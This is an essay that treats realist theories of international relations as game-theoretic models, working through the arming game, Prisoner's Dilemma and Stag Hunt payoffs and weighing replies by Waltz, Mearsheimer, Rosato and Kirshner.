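# Realism in international relations as a formal decision model: what it leaves out and how realists reply

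## Realism and its payoff matrices

Realism is a family of theories that explain world politics mainly by power and by states' need to protect themselves. It starts from anarchy, which in this field means the absence of any authority above states that could enforce agreements or protect them, not chaos. A government that fears its neighbour has no police to call, so it relies on its own army and whatever allies it can find. Realists infer that states are the actors that matter most, that they compete above all for security and power, and that moral rules only weakly constrain how they treat one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* traces the idea to Thucydides, the Greek historian who attributed the Peloponnesian War to Sparta's fear of growing Athenian power rather than to the quarrels just before the fighting. Since the 1950s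 scholars have often written the same idea as a game, and much of the dispute over realism is now about what such a game leaves out.

Realists disagree about where the struggle comes from. The older version, classical realism, is associated with E. H. Carr, who attacked believers in the League of Nations in 1939, and Hans Morgenthau, a German émigré whose *Politics among Nations* (1948) became the standard textbook. Morgenthau traced conflict to a human lust for power. Classical realists worked from history and judgement, and they prized prudence in a statesman, by which they meant the ability to weigh an action by its likely political consequences.

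Structural realism is the realism of Kenneth Waltz and his successors. Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) set human nature aside and took microeconomics as its model. It treats states like firms in a market. They have to survive, whatever goes on inside them, and outcomes follow from anarchy and the distribution of power. John Mearsheimer's offensive realism adds that states seek as much power as they can because they cannot be sure of others' intentions. Structural realism is already close to a game-theoretic model because it treats states such as Sweden and North Korea as the same kind of unit, with different amounts of power.

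### The arming game

In *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, Zagare and Slantchev define a game as any situation in which the outcome depends on the choices of two or more actors. To describe a game, a modeller must specify the players, the options open to each, and each player's payoff, or how much that player values the result, for every combination of options. If there are two players with two options each, a table called a payoff matrix can show all of this.

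The model has two states, A and B, and treats each state as a unitary actor, meaning one decision-maker with one set of preferences. Each must either arm or restrain itself without knowing what the other has chosen. Each ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as arming alone (4), joint restraint (3), joint arming (2) and restraining itself alone (1). A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B restrains | B arms |
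|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by restraining. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 1 by restraining. Arming is therefore A's dominant option, meaning it is better whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both states arm and each gets 2. This result is an equilibrium because neither state can gain by changing only its own choice. A state that disarmed alone would get 1 instead of 2. If both restrained, each would get 3, but that is not an equilibrium because either state could get 4 by arming while the other restrained.

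The arming game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each side does better by defecting (arming) whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation (restraint) to joint defection. The name comes from a story that the Princeton mathematician A. W. Tucker told to psychology students about two prisoners whom the police question separately. Each has reason to inform on the other, though both would do better if both kept quiet. According to Zagare and Slantchev, scholars of conflict saw almost at once that the story could explain costly arms races that leave neither side safer. The matrix reflects anarchy because it includes no penalty for cheating. A and B could sign a treaty of restraint, but nobody stands above them to punish a violation, so the treaty would not change their payoffs.

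Suppose that A tries to guess what B will do. The standard tool is expected utility, the value of an option found by weighting each possible result's value by its probability. Let *p* be the probability, in A's eyes, that B restrains:

- Arming is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*.
- Restraining is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*.

Arming has an expected payoff exactly 1 higher than restraint at every value of *p*. A would arm even if its spies proved that B was certain to restrain. This is odd in a model that people use to illustrate mutual fear, because fear plays no part in A's choice. A arms against a harmless B because it ranks advantage above peace, and it has that ranking only because the modeller assigned 4 to advantage and 3 to peace.

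Restraint can be rational if the game is repeated. Suppose that the states play every year, that each values next year's payoff at a fraction *d* of this year's, and that each restrains until the other arms and then arms for good. Mutual restraint yields 3 a year. Cheating yields 4 once and 2 in every later year. Restraint is at least as good as cheating if 3/(1 − *d*) is at least 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which means *d* must be at least one half. Michael Taylor proved a result of this kind in 1976 for a restricted set of strategies, and Zagare and Slantchev report that realists and their liberal critics continued to draw opposite conclusions from it. The realists have a point, because the calculation assumes that each state can see the other cheat and that a state caught off guard survives to play the following year.

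### Jervis and the Stag Hunt

The most influential use of these tables in realist thought is in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978). The security dilemma is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. Between the wars, Britain wanted a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open. A navy that strong could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade, so it threatened Japan whether or not anybody in London wished Japan harm. Jervis wanted to know why the dilemma is sometimes ruinous and sometimes barely noticeable, even though anarchy is constant.

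Part of the answer lay in comparing the Prisoner's Dilemma with a second game, which takes its name from a story of Rousseau's. Some hunters can trap a stag if all of them stay at their posts, and each would rather have stag than anything else. If one runs off after a rabbit, the others go hungry. In a Stag Hunt, also called a trust dilemma or assurance game, each side prefers joint restraint to everything else but restrains only if it trusts the other to. The arming game becomes a Stag Hunt if its top two payoffs change places, with 4 for joint restraint and 3 for arming alone. (Jervis's own tables number the outcomes from 1 for the best to 4 for the worst.) Joint restraint is now an equilibrium. So is joint arming, and the sums come out differently:

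- Restraining is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*.
- Arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*.

A does better to restrain only if *p*, the chance that the other state restrains, is above one half. A state that wants only peace but puts *p* at 40 per cent will arm out of fear, and its arming gives the other state a reason to think worse of it.

The sizes of the payoffs now matter as well as their order. If A is so exposed that restraining alone means conquest, that outcome might be worth −5 to A instead of 1. A would still rank the four outcomes in the same order, but it would have to be more than seven-eighths sure that B will restrain before restraining itself. If A could absorb a surprise fairly well, the same outcome might be worth 1.5, and A would only have to be more than one-third sure. A modeller who knows only how a state ranks the outcomes can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, but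 solving this game also requires knowing how much the state prefers one outcome to another.

Jervis thought that this kind of vulnerability drives the dilemma more strongly than anything else, and cited Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars as an example. Both states lived under the same anarchy, but a misjudgment would have hurt Austria more. Britain, a stable island, could wait for an aggressor to reveal its intentions. Austria had strong powers all around it and could not wait, so its minister Metternich claimed a right to police the internal affairs of smaller neighbours.

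Cooperation also becomes more likely if joint restraint brings more, if exploiting the other side brings less, or if joint arming is worse for both. It helps, too, if each side has better reason to expect restraint from the other. Inspections are meant to provide that reason, and governments can add to it by splitting one large bargain into many small ones, so that a single act of cheating gains little. But if joint arming becomes the worst result for both, the game turns into Chicken, in which the best reply to a rival who stands firm is to give way. A state can then gain by convincing the other that it will not budge. De Gaulle did this to his partners by threatening to break up the Common Market, which all of them valued.

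Officials have also ranked outcomes in this way. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to stay where it was. The memorandum recommended building, but it omitted the case in which neither side built, which Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. The listed cases show that Britain should build if Russia does. To show that building was dominant, the memorandum also had to show that Britain should build if Russia didn't. That comparison requires the missing case, and without it nobody can tell whether the two empires were in a Prisoner's Dilemma or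 a Stag Hunt.

Jervis also considered weapons and geography. He asked whether attack or defence has the advantage, which depends partly on whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of attacking force, and partly on whether it is better to strike first than to wait. His second question was whether a state's rivals can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. The answers to the two questions combine into four possible worlds.

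| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors | A dilemma, but states can often be secure at the same time |
| **Postures differ** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; others get warning of it | Doubly stable |

Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world. Bismarck's quick, easy victories had persuaded statesmen that attack wins, so each army wanted to move first. The war then showed that trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. Jervis thinks the powers would have been in the doubly stable world all along if they had understood their weapons. The payoffs that explain behaviour are therefore the ones leaders believe they face, and a modeller who filled in the table from the actual military technology of 1914 would have predicted peace. Jervis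 admits that his theory does not easily explain how the same powers, with much the same beliefs, had got through a series of earlier crises without war.

### How a tradition of judgement took up games

Little in classical realism pointed towards game theory. In 1946 Morgenthau published a book against what he called "scientific man", who believes that reason can explain and control society as it has mastered nature. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* had introduced game theory two years earlier. Its first military applications modelled battles as zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In 1954, for instance, O. G. Haywood analysed two battles of the Second World War and found that the commanders' choices had been in equilibrium. Zagare and Slantchev judge that such work had little or no effect on the study of international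 relations.

Bessner and Guilhot point out in *Who Decides?* that a leader facing nuclear war would have had no precedent, battlefield experience or reliable data to go on, and that strategists such as Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn were looking for some logic to use instead. Nuclear war is also not zero-sum, since both sides can lose nearly everything. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) built a theory on this mixture of conflict and common interest. Even John Strachey, a former British defence minister, told Schelling that he had not grasped, until he read the book, that conflict and common interest could be parts of one structure.

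In Schelling's best-known example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to. Schelling gave each side 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 for attacking alone, 0 if both attack, and −0.5 if only the other attacks. These payoffs make the game a Stag Hunt. He then added a chance *q* that a side attacks even after deciding not to, through error or irrationality. If both decide on peace, each can expect (1 − *q*)². A side that attacks while the other has decided on peace can expect 0.5(1 − *q*). When *q* is 0.2, peace yields 0.64 and attacking yields 0.4, so peace holds. When *q* is 0.8, peace yields 0.04 and attacking yields 0.1, so the players are in a Prisoner's Dilemma even though neither wants conquest. The change occurs at *q* = 0.5. In this model, the added risk either leaves the decision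 for peace unchanged or leads both sides to attack. Suspicion does not gradually build on itself, as Schelling had expected it might.

He was still wary of this approach. He assumed rational behaviour because the assumption was "a productive one" for building theory, but he warned that the results might be a caricature. He complained that social scientists were too willing to treat strategy as "solely a branch of mathematics". He argued that two players who must coordinate rely on hints and shared associations, and that no analyst can deduce in advance which hints will be understood, any more than one can prove that a joke is funny. By 1980 he thought that most game theorists had stayed at the mathematical frontier despite this complaint.

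Scholars dispute how realists came to accept the new language. Guilhot's *Cyborg Pantocrator* (2011) describes realists moving "almost seamlessly" from decisionism to rational choice. Decisionism, usually linked with the German jurist Carl Schmitt, is the view that politics rests on decisions which no rule or reason can guide. Rational choice looks like the opposite, since it explains decisions as the consistent pursuit of ranked preferences. In Guilhot's telling, the scholars who brought in game theory were mostly trained as realists, among them Morton Kaplan, a pupil of the realist William Fox, and they kept realism's picture of power politics while replacing its underlying philosophy. Bessner and Guilhot also see a resemblance between the two approaches. They cite the political scientist Karl Deutsch, who noticed that game theory's demand for consistent rankings implies one sharply defined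 place of final decision in every country, much as Schmitt's idea of sovereignty did. Rational choice also appealed to the early realists politically, according to Catlin's account of Guilhot's later book *After the Enlightenment* (2017), because they distrusted public opinion and it offered a way to justify decisions without a democratic mandate.

Oren (2012), in *Article Review 12*, accepts that the newcomers were restating realism, not attacking it. He doubts Guilhot's further claim that the old realists opposed them out of a misunderstanding, because the newcomers promised to make American foreign policy more rational, an ambition Morgenthau had written against. Emily Hauptmann, in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XXI 1*, is also not fully convinced of the link between decisionism and rational choice. The continuity of people does seem better established than the continuity of ideas. Both approaches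 are concerned with emergencies, but they have little else in common, since decisionists think reason fails in an emergency and rational choice theorists use it to compute the best response. The change was quick. By the mid-1960s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most American students of international relations were learning game theory, quantitative research and other new social science techniques.

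Critics say this form of realism omits three things. The first is the objectives states actually have and how they come to have them, because the model fixes the payoffs before play begins. The second is morality, meaning what leaders and their publics believe they owe to others or would refuse to do under any circumstances. The third is local and institutional knowledge, which people gain by working in a particular country, ministry or command and mostly don't write down.

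## Deciding which realism the model represents

Many realists would reply that they never held this model. Morgenthau denied that anyone could reduce politics to calculation. Waltz said that his theory did not need rational states. Walt (1999), a realist of the next generation, attacked formal modelling itself. Mearsheimer, however, thinks that realism does need rational states, and he co-wrote a book arguing that most states are rational. The reply may therefore work for only some realists, and whether it works also depends on what an analyst wants to use the matrix for.

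### Realists who did without calculation

In *Scientific Man versus Power Politics* (1946), Morgenthau wrote that mastering politics takes "not the rationality of the engineer but the wisdom and the moral strength" of a statesman. He thought a scholar could at most trace the tendencies present in a situation. He could therefore have agreed that A is tempted to arm in the arming game and still denied that the table determines whether A will.

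Yet Morgenthau also wrote that objective laws rooted in human nature govern politics, and that sound policy follows the national interest, even if the content of that interest changes with the period and the culture. A state with a national interest has something close to a single ranking of outcomes. Slenzok (2025), in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, points out that Morgenthau, like later realists, treats the state as a unitary actor. Morgenthau can fairly reject the model's arithmetic, but it is harder for him to reject its assumption that each state is a single player with one set of payoffs.

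Waltz's denial matters more here, since structural realism already looks so much like a game. Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, quotes his statement that "The theory requires no assumptions of rationality." Waltz thought foreign policy was too complicated to expect leaders to calculate precisely. He relied instead on selection, in which states that follow successful practices tend to rise and states that ignore the balance of power tend to suffer. He wanted to explain recurring results, such as the coalitions that form against an aggressive state, or the greater stability of a world with two great powers. Explaining why a particular government went to war would take a separate theory of foreign policy, one that accounts for what happens inside the state. Waltz answered complaints about how much he had left out by saying that a theory is "a necessarily slender explanatory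 construct" and was never supposed to cover everything important.

Selection can produce some of the same results as rationality in a game. Suppose that many states meet in pairs and that each arms or restrains itself out of habit. Let *p* now be the share of states that restrain. On average, a restraining state gets 1 + 2*p* and an arming state gets 2 + 2*p*. These formulas are the same as in the original arming game, but their meaning is different. Arming states do better by 1 whatever the mix, so if the worse-off states copy the better-off ones, or disappear, every state ends up armed although no government has calculated anything. Kahler (1998), in *Rationality in International Relations*, remarked that the actors' rationality may look superfluous under this sort of competition.

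Selection determines much less in a Stag Hunt. If *p* is the share of states that restrain, restraining states average 1 + 3*p* and arming states 2 + *p*, so whichever habit starts with more than half of the states takes over. An analyst therefore has to know the starting mix to predict the outcome. That mix depends on history, which Waltz's theory leaves out.

Selection also needs many competitors, and there are never many great powers. Kirshner (2023), in *Classical Realism in World Politics*, thinks that Waltz misread his own economics. A wheat farmer takes the market price as given because one farm is too small to move it. Waltz's states are supposed to take the pressures of the international system as given in the same way, but Waltz also said that a theory of international politics must be about the great powers. Great powers look much more like the few firms in an oligopoly, which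 watch one another and whose choices help shape the market. Kirshner adds that economic theory does not predict that such firms will balance against each other, since they have more to gain by colluding.

The remark about collusion proves less than it seems to, since both states in the arming game would gain from joint restraint and neither restrains. But Kirshner's broader claim, that a few large rivals can end up in several different places, is sound, and the repeated arming game is an example. Anyone who writes Waltz's theory as a two-player matrix has already given up the picture of states as wheat farmers, because game theory is the tool economists use for small numbers of rivals who affect one another.

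### Why Mearsheimer wants rational states

Mearsheimer's disagreement with Waltz starts from a distinction between miscalculating and being foolish. For Mearsheimer, a rational state pays attention to its surroundings, tries to gauge what other states want and how they will respond, and weighs each option's costs, benefits and chances of success over both the short and the long run. It can still miscalculate, because rivals hide their strength and aims and nobody knows for sure how an army will perform until it fights. Waltz's states go wrong through foolishness, ignoring information that matters or attending to information that doesn't, often because some group at home has pushed its own agenda.

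If great powers often behave like that, Waltz's theory cannot explain why either world war broke out. Waltz accepted this, since he wanted to explain outcomes, not behaviour. Mearsheimer replies that outcomes mostly result from what the great powers do, and that states that keep misreading the danger from an aggressor can't be expected to form a coalition in time. The other powers failed to balance effectively against Prussia between 1862 and 1870, and again against Germany in the 1930s. A coalition did eventually defeat Hitler, but Mearsheimer asks what would have happened if Germany had not invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and notes that Germany nearly knocked the Soviets out of the war that autumn. He also cites three cases listed by Stephen Van Evera in which no effective coalition formed and one power came to dominate: Rome, the Ch'in dynasty in China, and the United States in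 the western hemisphere.

The objection is too strong as a general principle, since an insurer can predict how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. But the insurer covers a great many houses, while Waltz's theory covers perhaps half a dozen great powers, any one of which can upset the whole pattern by failing to act. Mearsheimer and Kirshner disagree about a good deal, but both of their criticisms weaken the theory because there are so few great powers.

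Mearsheimer's other argument is about how sensible states should act in a world that contains reckless ones. In the Stag Hunt, a state that would be conquered if it alone showed restraint had to be more than seven-eighths sure of its rival's restraint. Such a state will therefore arm, however peaceful it is, if there is more than a one-in-eight chance that its rival is reckless and will arm regardless. Its arming may well provoke the rival further. Mearsheimer concludes that Waltz's world should be more violent than Waltz thought, and that rational states in it should sometimes take risks to gain power. He suggests that a preventive war against Germany in 1936 would have been better than what followed. He may be right, but a government facing a rising power does not know what that power will go on to do, and the same reasoning would justify attacks on states that were never going to be reckless.

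He ends by suggesting that Waltz's theory works best as advice. It describes how states would behave if they were sensible, and Waltz thought that sensible states would cause little trouble. Charles Glaser, another structural realist, had presented his own theory as an account of what states should do to achieve their goals, because he judged that they often fail to do it.

Mearsheimer's own theory has no such modesty. Slenzok sets out the five assumptions from *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001):

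1. No authority stands above states.
2. Great powers have some offensive capability, so they can hurt one another.
3. States can never be sure of other states' intentions.
4. Survival is the primary goal of great powers, and it means keeping their territory and the autonomy of their domestic political order.
5. Great powers are rational actors, which think strategically about how to survive.

From these Mearsheimer concludes that a state is safest when it is the strongest. Great powers therefore try to dominate their own region, since the oceans keep them from dominating the whole world, and try to stop any other state from dominating another region. Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, still treats great power competition as endemic, and a summary in India's World quotes him as saying that "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete".

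Most of the arming game follows from the list. Anarchy explains why the table has no penalty for cheating. Offensive capability explains why restraining alone is the worst result, and doubt about intentions keeps *p* below 1. Rationality lets the analyst solve the game. But nothing on the list implies that a state prefers arming alone to joint restraint. A state that wanted only to survive might well prefer joint restraint to everything else, which would make the game a Stag Hunt. To get a Prisoner's Dilemma, the analyst has to add that a state is safer with an advantage over its rival than with mutual restraint. An analyst who writes 4 for arming alone therefore assumes very nearly what offensive realism is supposed to prove.

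Critics have attacked the same step in prose. Slenzok, whose main objection is to treating survival as an absolute goal, notes that several writers think Mearsheimer's assumptions add nothing to Waltz's, though the two men reach opposite conclusions. A state may benefit from being a hegemon and still be unwise to try to become one. Mearsheimer discusses five bids for regional hegemony. Napoleon's, Germany's two and Japan's failed, while the American one succeeded against unusually weak neighbours.

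Suppose that hegemony is worth 4, a secure peace 3, and ruin 1. A bid for hegemony with a chance *x* of success is worth 4*x* + 1(1 − *x*), which beats peace only if *x* is above two-thirds. At the historical rate of one success in five, the bid is worth 1.6. If the alternative is an armed stand-off worth 2, the chance of success need only be above one-third, but that is still higher than the historical rate. Mearsheimer can reply that rational powers hold back when the obstacles are too great, so a well-judged bid has better odds than the average one. That is a fair reply, and five cases are a small sample anyway. But he must then accept that Germany and Japan either misjudged badly or took a reasonable gamble and lost. He has since argued that the gamble was reasonable.

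### Rationality as theory and debate

Mearsheimer and Rosato (2023), in *How States Think*, argue that most states are rational most of the time, even when their policies fail. Gluck (2023), in *What Makes a State Rational?*, explains their definition. A state has goal rationality if it puts survival first. Such a state may care deeply about international law, for instance, but will break it if it believes its survival is at stake. Strategic rationality concerns the choice of means. It requires individual policymakers to work from credible theories and the government to combine their views through deliberation.

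Mearsheimer and Rosato define a theory as a simplified description of how some part of the world works. It is credible if its assumptions are realistic, its causal logic is consistent and the evidence supports it. They accept three broad families of theory: realism, liberalism (states can gain by cooperating, for example through institutions) and constructivism (ideas shape world politics more than material forces do). Deliberation can be very short if all the policymakers start from the same theory and prefer the same policy. Otherwise they may debate until they agree, or fail to agree and leave the choice to whoever has the final say. The debate must be "robust and uninhibited", and the decision is nonrational if officials silence colleagues, lie to them or withhold information.

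The two authors don't judge a decision's rationality by its outcome, so they classify Germany's decision for war in 1914, its invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor as rational. Their exceptions include the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 and the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

This definition is meant as an alternative to expected utility. Mearsheimer and Rosato think that expected utility suits situations in which people have plenty of information, and that international politics is not one of them. A French minister in 1938 had no run of similar cases for working out the chance that Hitler would stop at Czechoslovakia, but he could have a view about how rising powers behave and why. Mearsheimer and Rosato add that the probabilities and values in a utility calculation reveal little about how leaders understood their situation.

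The model loses predictive power under the new definition. When the Clinton administration debated whether to enlarge NATO, some American officials reasoned from liberal theories and others from realist ones. Mearsheimer and Rosato count the decision to enlarge as rational because the theories were credible and the debate was open. By the same test, a decision not to enlarge could also have been rational.

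The problem is worse for a matrix. Suppose A's leaders hold a realist theory, believe they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and arm. B's leaders hold a liberal theory, believe they are in a Stag Hunt, and think there is a 70 per cent chance that A will show restraint. They calculate an expected payoff of 3.1 for restraint and 2.7 for arming, so they choose restraint. Both governments are rational, because they have debated freely and used credible theories. Yet A is armed and B is exposed, which is not an equilibrium in either game, because B would do better to arm.

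A reviewer for the Independent Institute remarks that *How States Think* is not a realist book, which seems right. If leaders can rationally follow liberal theories, then we can't expect great powers to seek as much power as they can just because they are rational. The book defends Mearsheimer's fifth assumption, that great powers are rational, but defines "rational" too loosely to support the conclusion he once drew from it.

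Gluck doubts that theorising differs much from the calculation it is supposed to replace, because anyone who holds a causal theory already thinks some results are more likely than others. The United States spends more on preventing terrorism than on preparing for a British landing in Massachusetts, obviously because its officials think terrorism is more probable. Gluck suspects that the authors' realism makes them reluctant to use probabilities, since many contemporary realists think a state must respond to the mere possibility of attack. If A ignores probabilities in the Stag Hunt and considers only the worst outcome of each choice, it will always arm, even against a rival that is almost certainly peaceful, because restraint can leave it with 1 and arming with no less than 2.

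Rational choice theorists also have an older answer to the complaint about missing information. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising expected utility, using probabilities that express personal degrees of belief. These probabilities don't have to be based on a series of past cases, so a shortage of information makes a leader's probabilities less reliable but doesn't make the method inapplicable. This is a good answer for the leader, but it helps the analyst less, because an analyst needs to see many choices to work out someone's beliefs from them, and a leader may face only one great crisis. In practice the analyst makes up the probabilities or, at best, argues for them from documents.

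*Critical Review* published a symposium on the book in 2024. In *How Political Psychologists Think*, Kertzer (2024) argued that Mearsheimer and Rosato had mistaken revisions of particular modelling assumptions for rejections of rationality itself. For example, a psychologist may find that leaders mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. The modeller can change the payoffs to fit this finding, and the leader still chooses the best option by those payoffs. Kertzer also thought that the book's conclusions went beyond its evidence.

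The game theorist Andrew Kydd contributed an essay called "Realism and Rational Choice". In an earlier textbook, *International Relations Theory*, he had defended theory by arguing that confused or inconsistent ideas are unlikely to produce solid answers. Mearsheimer and Rosato hold credible theories to the same standard, so the two sides are closer on this point than their argument about expected utility suggests. They disagree about whether a rational government must also assign probabilities and utilities to outcomes, or act as though it did. In *Homo Theoreticus* (2024), Mearsheimer and Rosato answer their critics' conceptual and empirical objections and discuss how rationality relates to realism. The title is their name for humans as creatures that think with theories.

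Engelsberg Ideas' *Realism meets reality* reports that the book's list of noncredible theories includes neoclassical realism, which adds domestic politics to structural realism, and audience costs theory, which holds that leaders who back down from public threats are punished at home. Formal models of crises often use audience costs, so a president who reasoned as many game theorists do could fail the book's test of rationality.

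The evidence on deliberation is thin as well. Mearsheimer and Rosato hold that French leaders agreed after the Munich crisis to deter Germany and seek a Soviet alliance. Gluck objects that their account doesn't rule out that the prime minister, Édouard Daladier, and a few senior officials bullied the others into line. For Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which they call rational in their preface, Mearsheimer and Rosato rely on a fifteen-year-old CIA memorandum and on the Russian foreign minister's word that leaders had worked together. Gluck points to evidence that many senior officials knew nothing of the plan in the preceding weeks. The historian Roberts (2024), in *Review of Mearsheimer Rosatos How States Think*, has the opposite worry. Governments often close down debate once they have made up their minds, as before the invasion of Iraq, and Roberts thinks this can be rational too.

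### Kirshner and the return to judgement

Kirshner agrees with Mearsheimer and Rosato that leaders carry theories in their heads and that nobody can know the odds, but he draws a much more sceptical conclusion, closer to Morgenthau's. Economists speak of risk when the probabilities are known, as with two dice, which add up to five about 11 per cent of the time. Under uncertainty nobody knows the probabilities, and Kirshner thinks that leaders deciding on war always face uncertainty. Rivals conceal their intentions, and leaders also don't know how the world works, so they have to guess at the effects of their own policies.

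Kirshner criticizes the literature on "rationalist explanations for war", particularly a premise of James Fearon's 1995 article. Fearon held that rational agents with identical information should assign the same probability to an uncertain outcome, so if two governments disagree about who would win a war, at least one must know something the other doesn't. Kirshner finds this wholly implausible, since dispassionate experts often disagree about the same evidence. He traces the premise to rational expectations theory in macroeconomics, in which everyone in the economy shares the correct model of it. As the economist Thomas Sargent put it, "All agents inside the model, the econometrician, and God share the same model." Kirshner's earlier article, *The Economic Sins of Modern IR Theory and the Classical Realist Alternative* (2015), argued that the global financial crisis had exposed the limits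 of this theory even in economics.

This is a serious objection to many models of war, but it doesn't apply to every game. The arming game doesn't require A and B to hold the same beliefs. In its Stag Hunt form, A can put *p* at 40 per cent and B at 90 per cent, and each can act sensibly on its own figure. But a model that allows this disagreement rules out few choices, because almost any choice makes sense given suitable beliefs. Those beliefs also have to come from outside the model, and Kirshner would say that they come from history.

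Kirshner uses British appeasement as an example. Structural realists usually explain it in one of two ways. Britain may have been passing the buck, arming slowly so that France would have to do more, or Neville Chamberlain may have been delaying a war he expected until Britain could rearm. Either explanation could be put into a matrix, but Kirshner thinks the evidence fits neither. Britain had sent sixty divisions to the western front in the First World War and pledged only two for the next war, with a hint of two or three more. That looks like buck-passing, but in Kirshner's view the government held back spending mainly out of concern for financial stability, which he considers largely misguided and politically motivated. He also thinks Chamberlain was trying to secure peace through concessions rather than delay a war. He explains these choices by the memory of the earlier war and by an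 elite that was fairly comfortable with a fascist Germany dominating the continent, neither of which appears in a structural model.

Kirshner's states are "rational muddlers", rational only in a loose sense. They know roughly what they want, can rank their preferences and choose strategies that fit together. An analyst can anticipate the range of things they might do, but not which they will choose. *Classical Realism Is Not Everything Everywhere*, his reply to a critic, restates the central claim that both power and purpose matter, and that domestic social and political factors shape purpose. He offers no rule for deciding which memory or ideology will count most in the next case, so two classical realists can explain the past equally well and still disagree about what a state will do next.

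### Matching a matrix to a realism

The reply that critics are attacking the wrong realism is thus partly right. It works for Morgenthau on calculation and for Waltz on rationality, but each avoids the criticism only by claiming less. A realist can't use Waltz to avoid the criticism about rationality and still claim Mearsheimer's predictions. Legro and Moravcsik's *Is Anybody Still a Realist?* (1999) makes a related complaint about realists who explain awkward cases by borrowing domestic politics, ideas or institutions from rival theories. Realism then fits more of the facts, but it becomes less definite and harder to tell apart from other theories. Mearsheimer regards the question of who counts as a realist as a matter of labels, but the answer also affects what a defender of the matrix is trying to establish with it.

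An analyst can check which realism the model represents by writing down, before solving the game, what the solution would be a claim about. The answer limits which versions of realism the matrix can represent. It also makes some of the three omissions (objectives, morality, and local and institutional knowledge) more serious than others.

| Realism behind the matrix | What the analyst may claim | Omissions still to answer |
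|---|---|---|
| Classical realism (Morgenthau, Kirshner) | The matrix illustrates one reading of one situation | The theory has room for objectives and morality, but the table leaves them out unless the analyst puts them in. Morgenthau's single national interest also hides what separate ministries know. |
| Waltz's structural realism | Many states face this pressure over time | All three, by design. They become faults once someone uses the matrix to forecast a particular decision. |
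| Offensive realism | Great powers will usually choose this way | All three in full, since the forecast is about actual choices |
| *How States Think* | These leaders saw their options this way | Survival outranks other objectives and moral rules. Records of debate bring in institutional knowledge, but only what reached the top. |
| Structural realism as advice (Glaser) | A state with these goals should choose this way | Morality above all, because advice about what to do needs a view of what is permissible. The adviser also needs to know the goals. |

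The moral gap can matter even when a theorist intends only to explain. Karkour (2026), in *Public intellectual and the prison of theory*, argues that Mearsheimer's theory sets limits, dictated by survival, on what states can do, but gives policymakers little guidance on dealing with the consequences. Mearsheimer comments publicly on Russia, China and Palestine, where people want that guidance.

The arming game in its original form, with 4 for arming alone, represents offensive realism, the only realism that ranks advantage over a rival above mutual restraint as a general rule. Waltz held that states care first about keeping their position, and that other states will combine against one that gains too much power. A table with two players has no third state to join such a coalition, so it cannot show the process that Waltz cared about most. Kirshner would want to know which two states these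 are and what happened to them in the last war. An analyst who uses this table to predict that two governments will arm is therefore relying on Mearsheimer. If someone asks whether those governments really want an advantage, the analyst cannot answer by saying that Waltz never assumed rationality.

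## Setting the payoffs: what states are assumed to want

An analyst who assigns a payoff of 4 to arming alone has decided what states want before solving the game. In *Realism, Game Theory, and Cooperation*, Jervis (1988) made this objection to the literature on cooperation under anarchy, which had grown partly out of his own 1978 article. He complained that scholars took preferences as given, without asking how often states really face a Prisoner's Dilemma or how their preferences form and change.

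The modellers were open about taking states' aims as given. In *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy*, his 1985 introduction to a collection of such work, Oye noted on the first page that the contributors "treat national preferences as sovereign". They wanted to know when states with given aims can cooperate, and left others to explain the aims. That division of labour is reasonable if somebody else has established the aims, but otherwise the payoffs are guesses.

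### How common is the Prisoner's Dilemma?

Oye explains that scholars study the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Chicken so much because cooperation in them is desirable but not automatic. Both sides prefer joint restraint to joint arming, but each would rather arm alone than restrain itself alone. The popularity of these games is therefore no evidence that states often face them.

Oye also passes on advice from the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner to consider common explanations before rare ones. An analyst who sees conflict should first suspect Deadlock, in which at least one side prefers joint arming to joint restraint, so the two sides have no common interest to pursue. An analyst who sees cooperation should first suspect Harmony, in which nobody is tempted to cheat. Oye's example of Harmony is a world of pure economic liberals, who would keep their markets open whatever other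 countries did. He considers such liberals more common among academic economists than among trade officials.

All four of the following games fit the arming table. They differ only in what the two states want.

| What each state wants | Arming alone | Joint restraint | Joint arming | Restraining alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An advantage over its rival (Prisoner's Dilemma) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Both arm |
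| Safety at the lowest cost (Stag Hunt) | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Both arm or both restrain, depending on trust |
| Forces for use at home or against third countries (Deadlock) | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Both arm |
| As few weapons as possible (Harmony) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | Both restrain |

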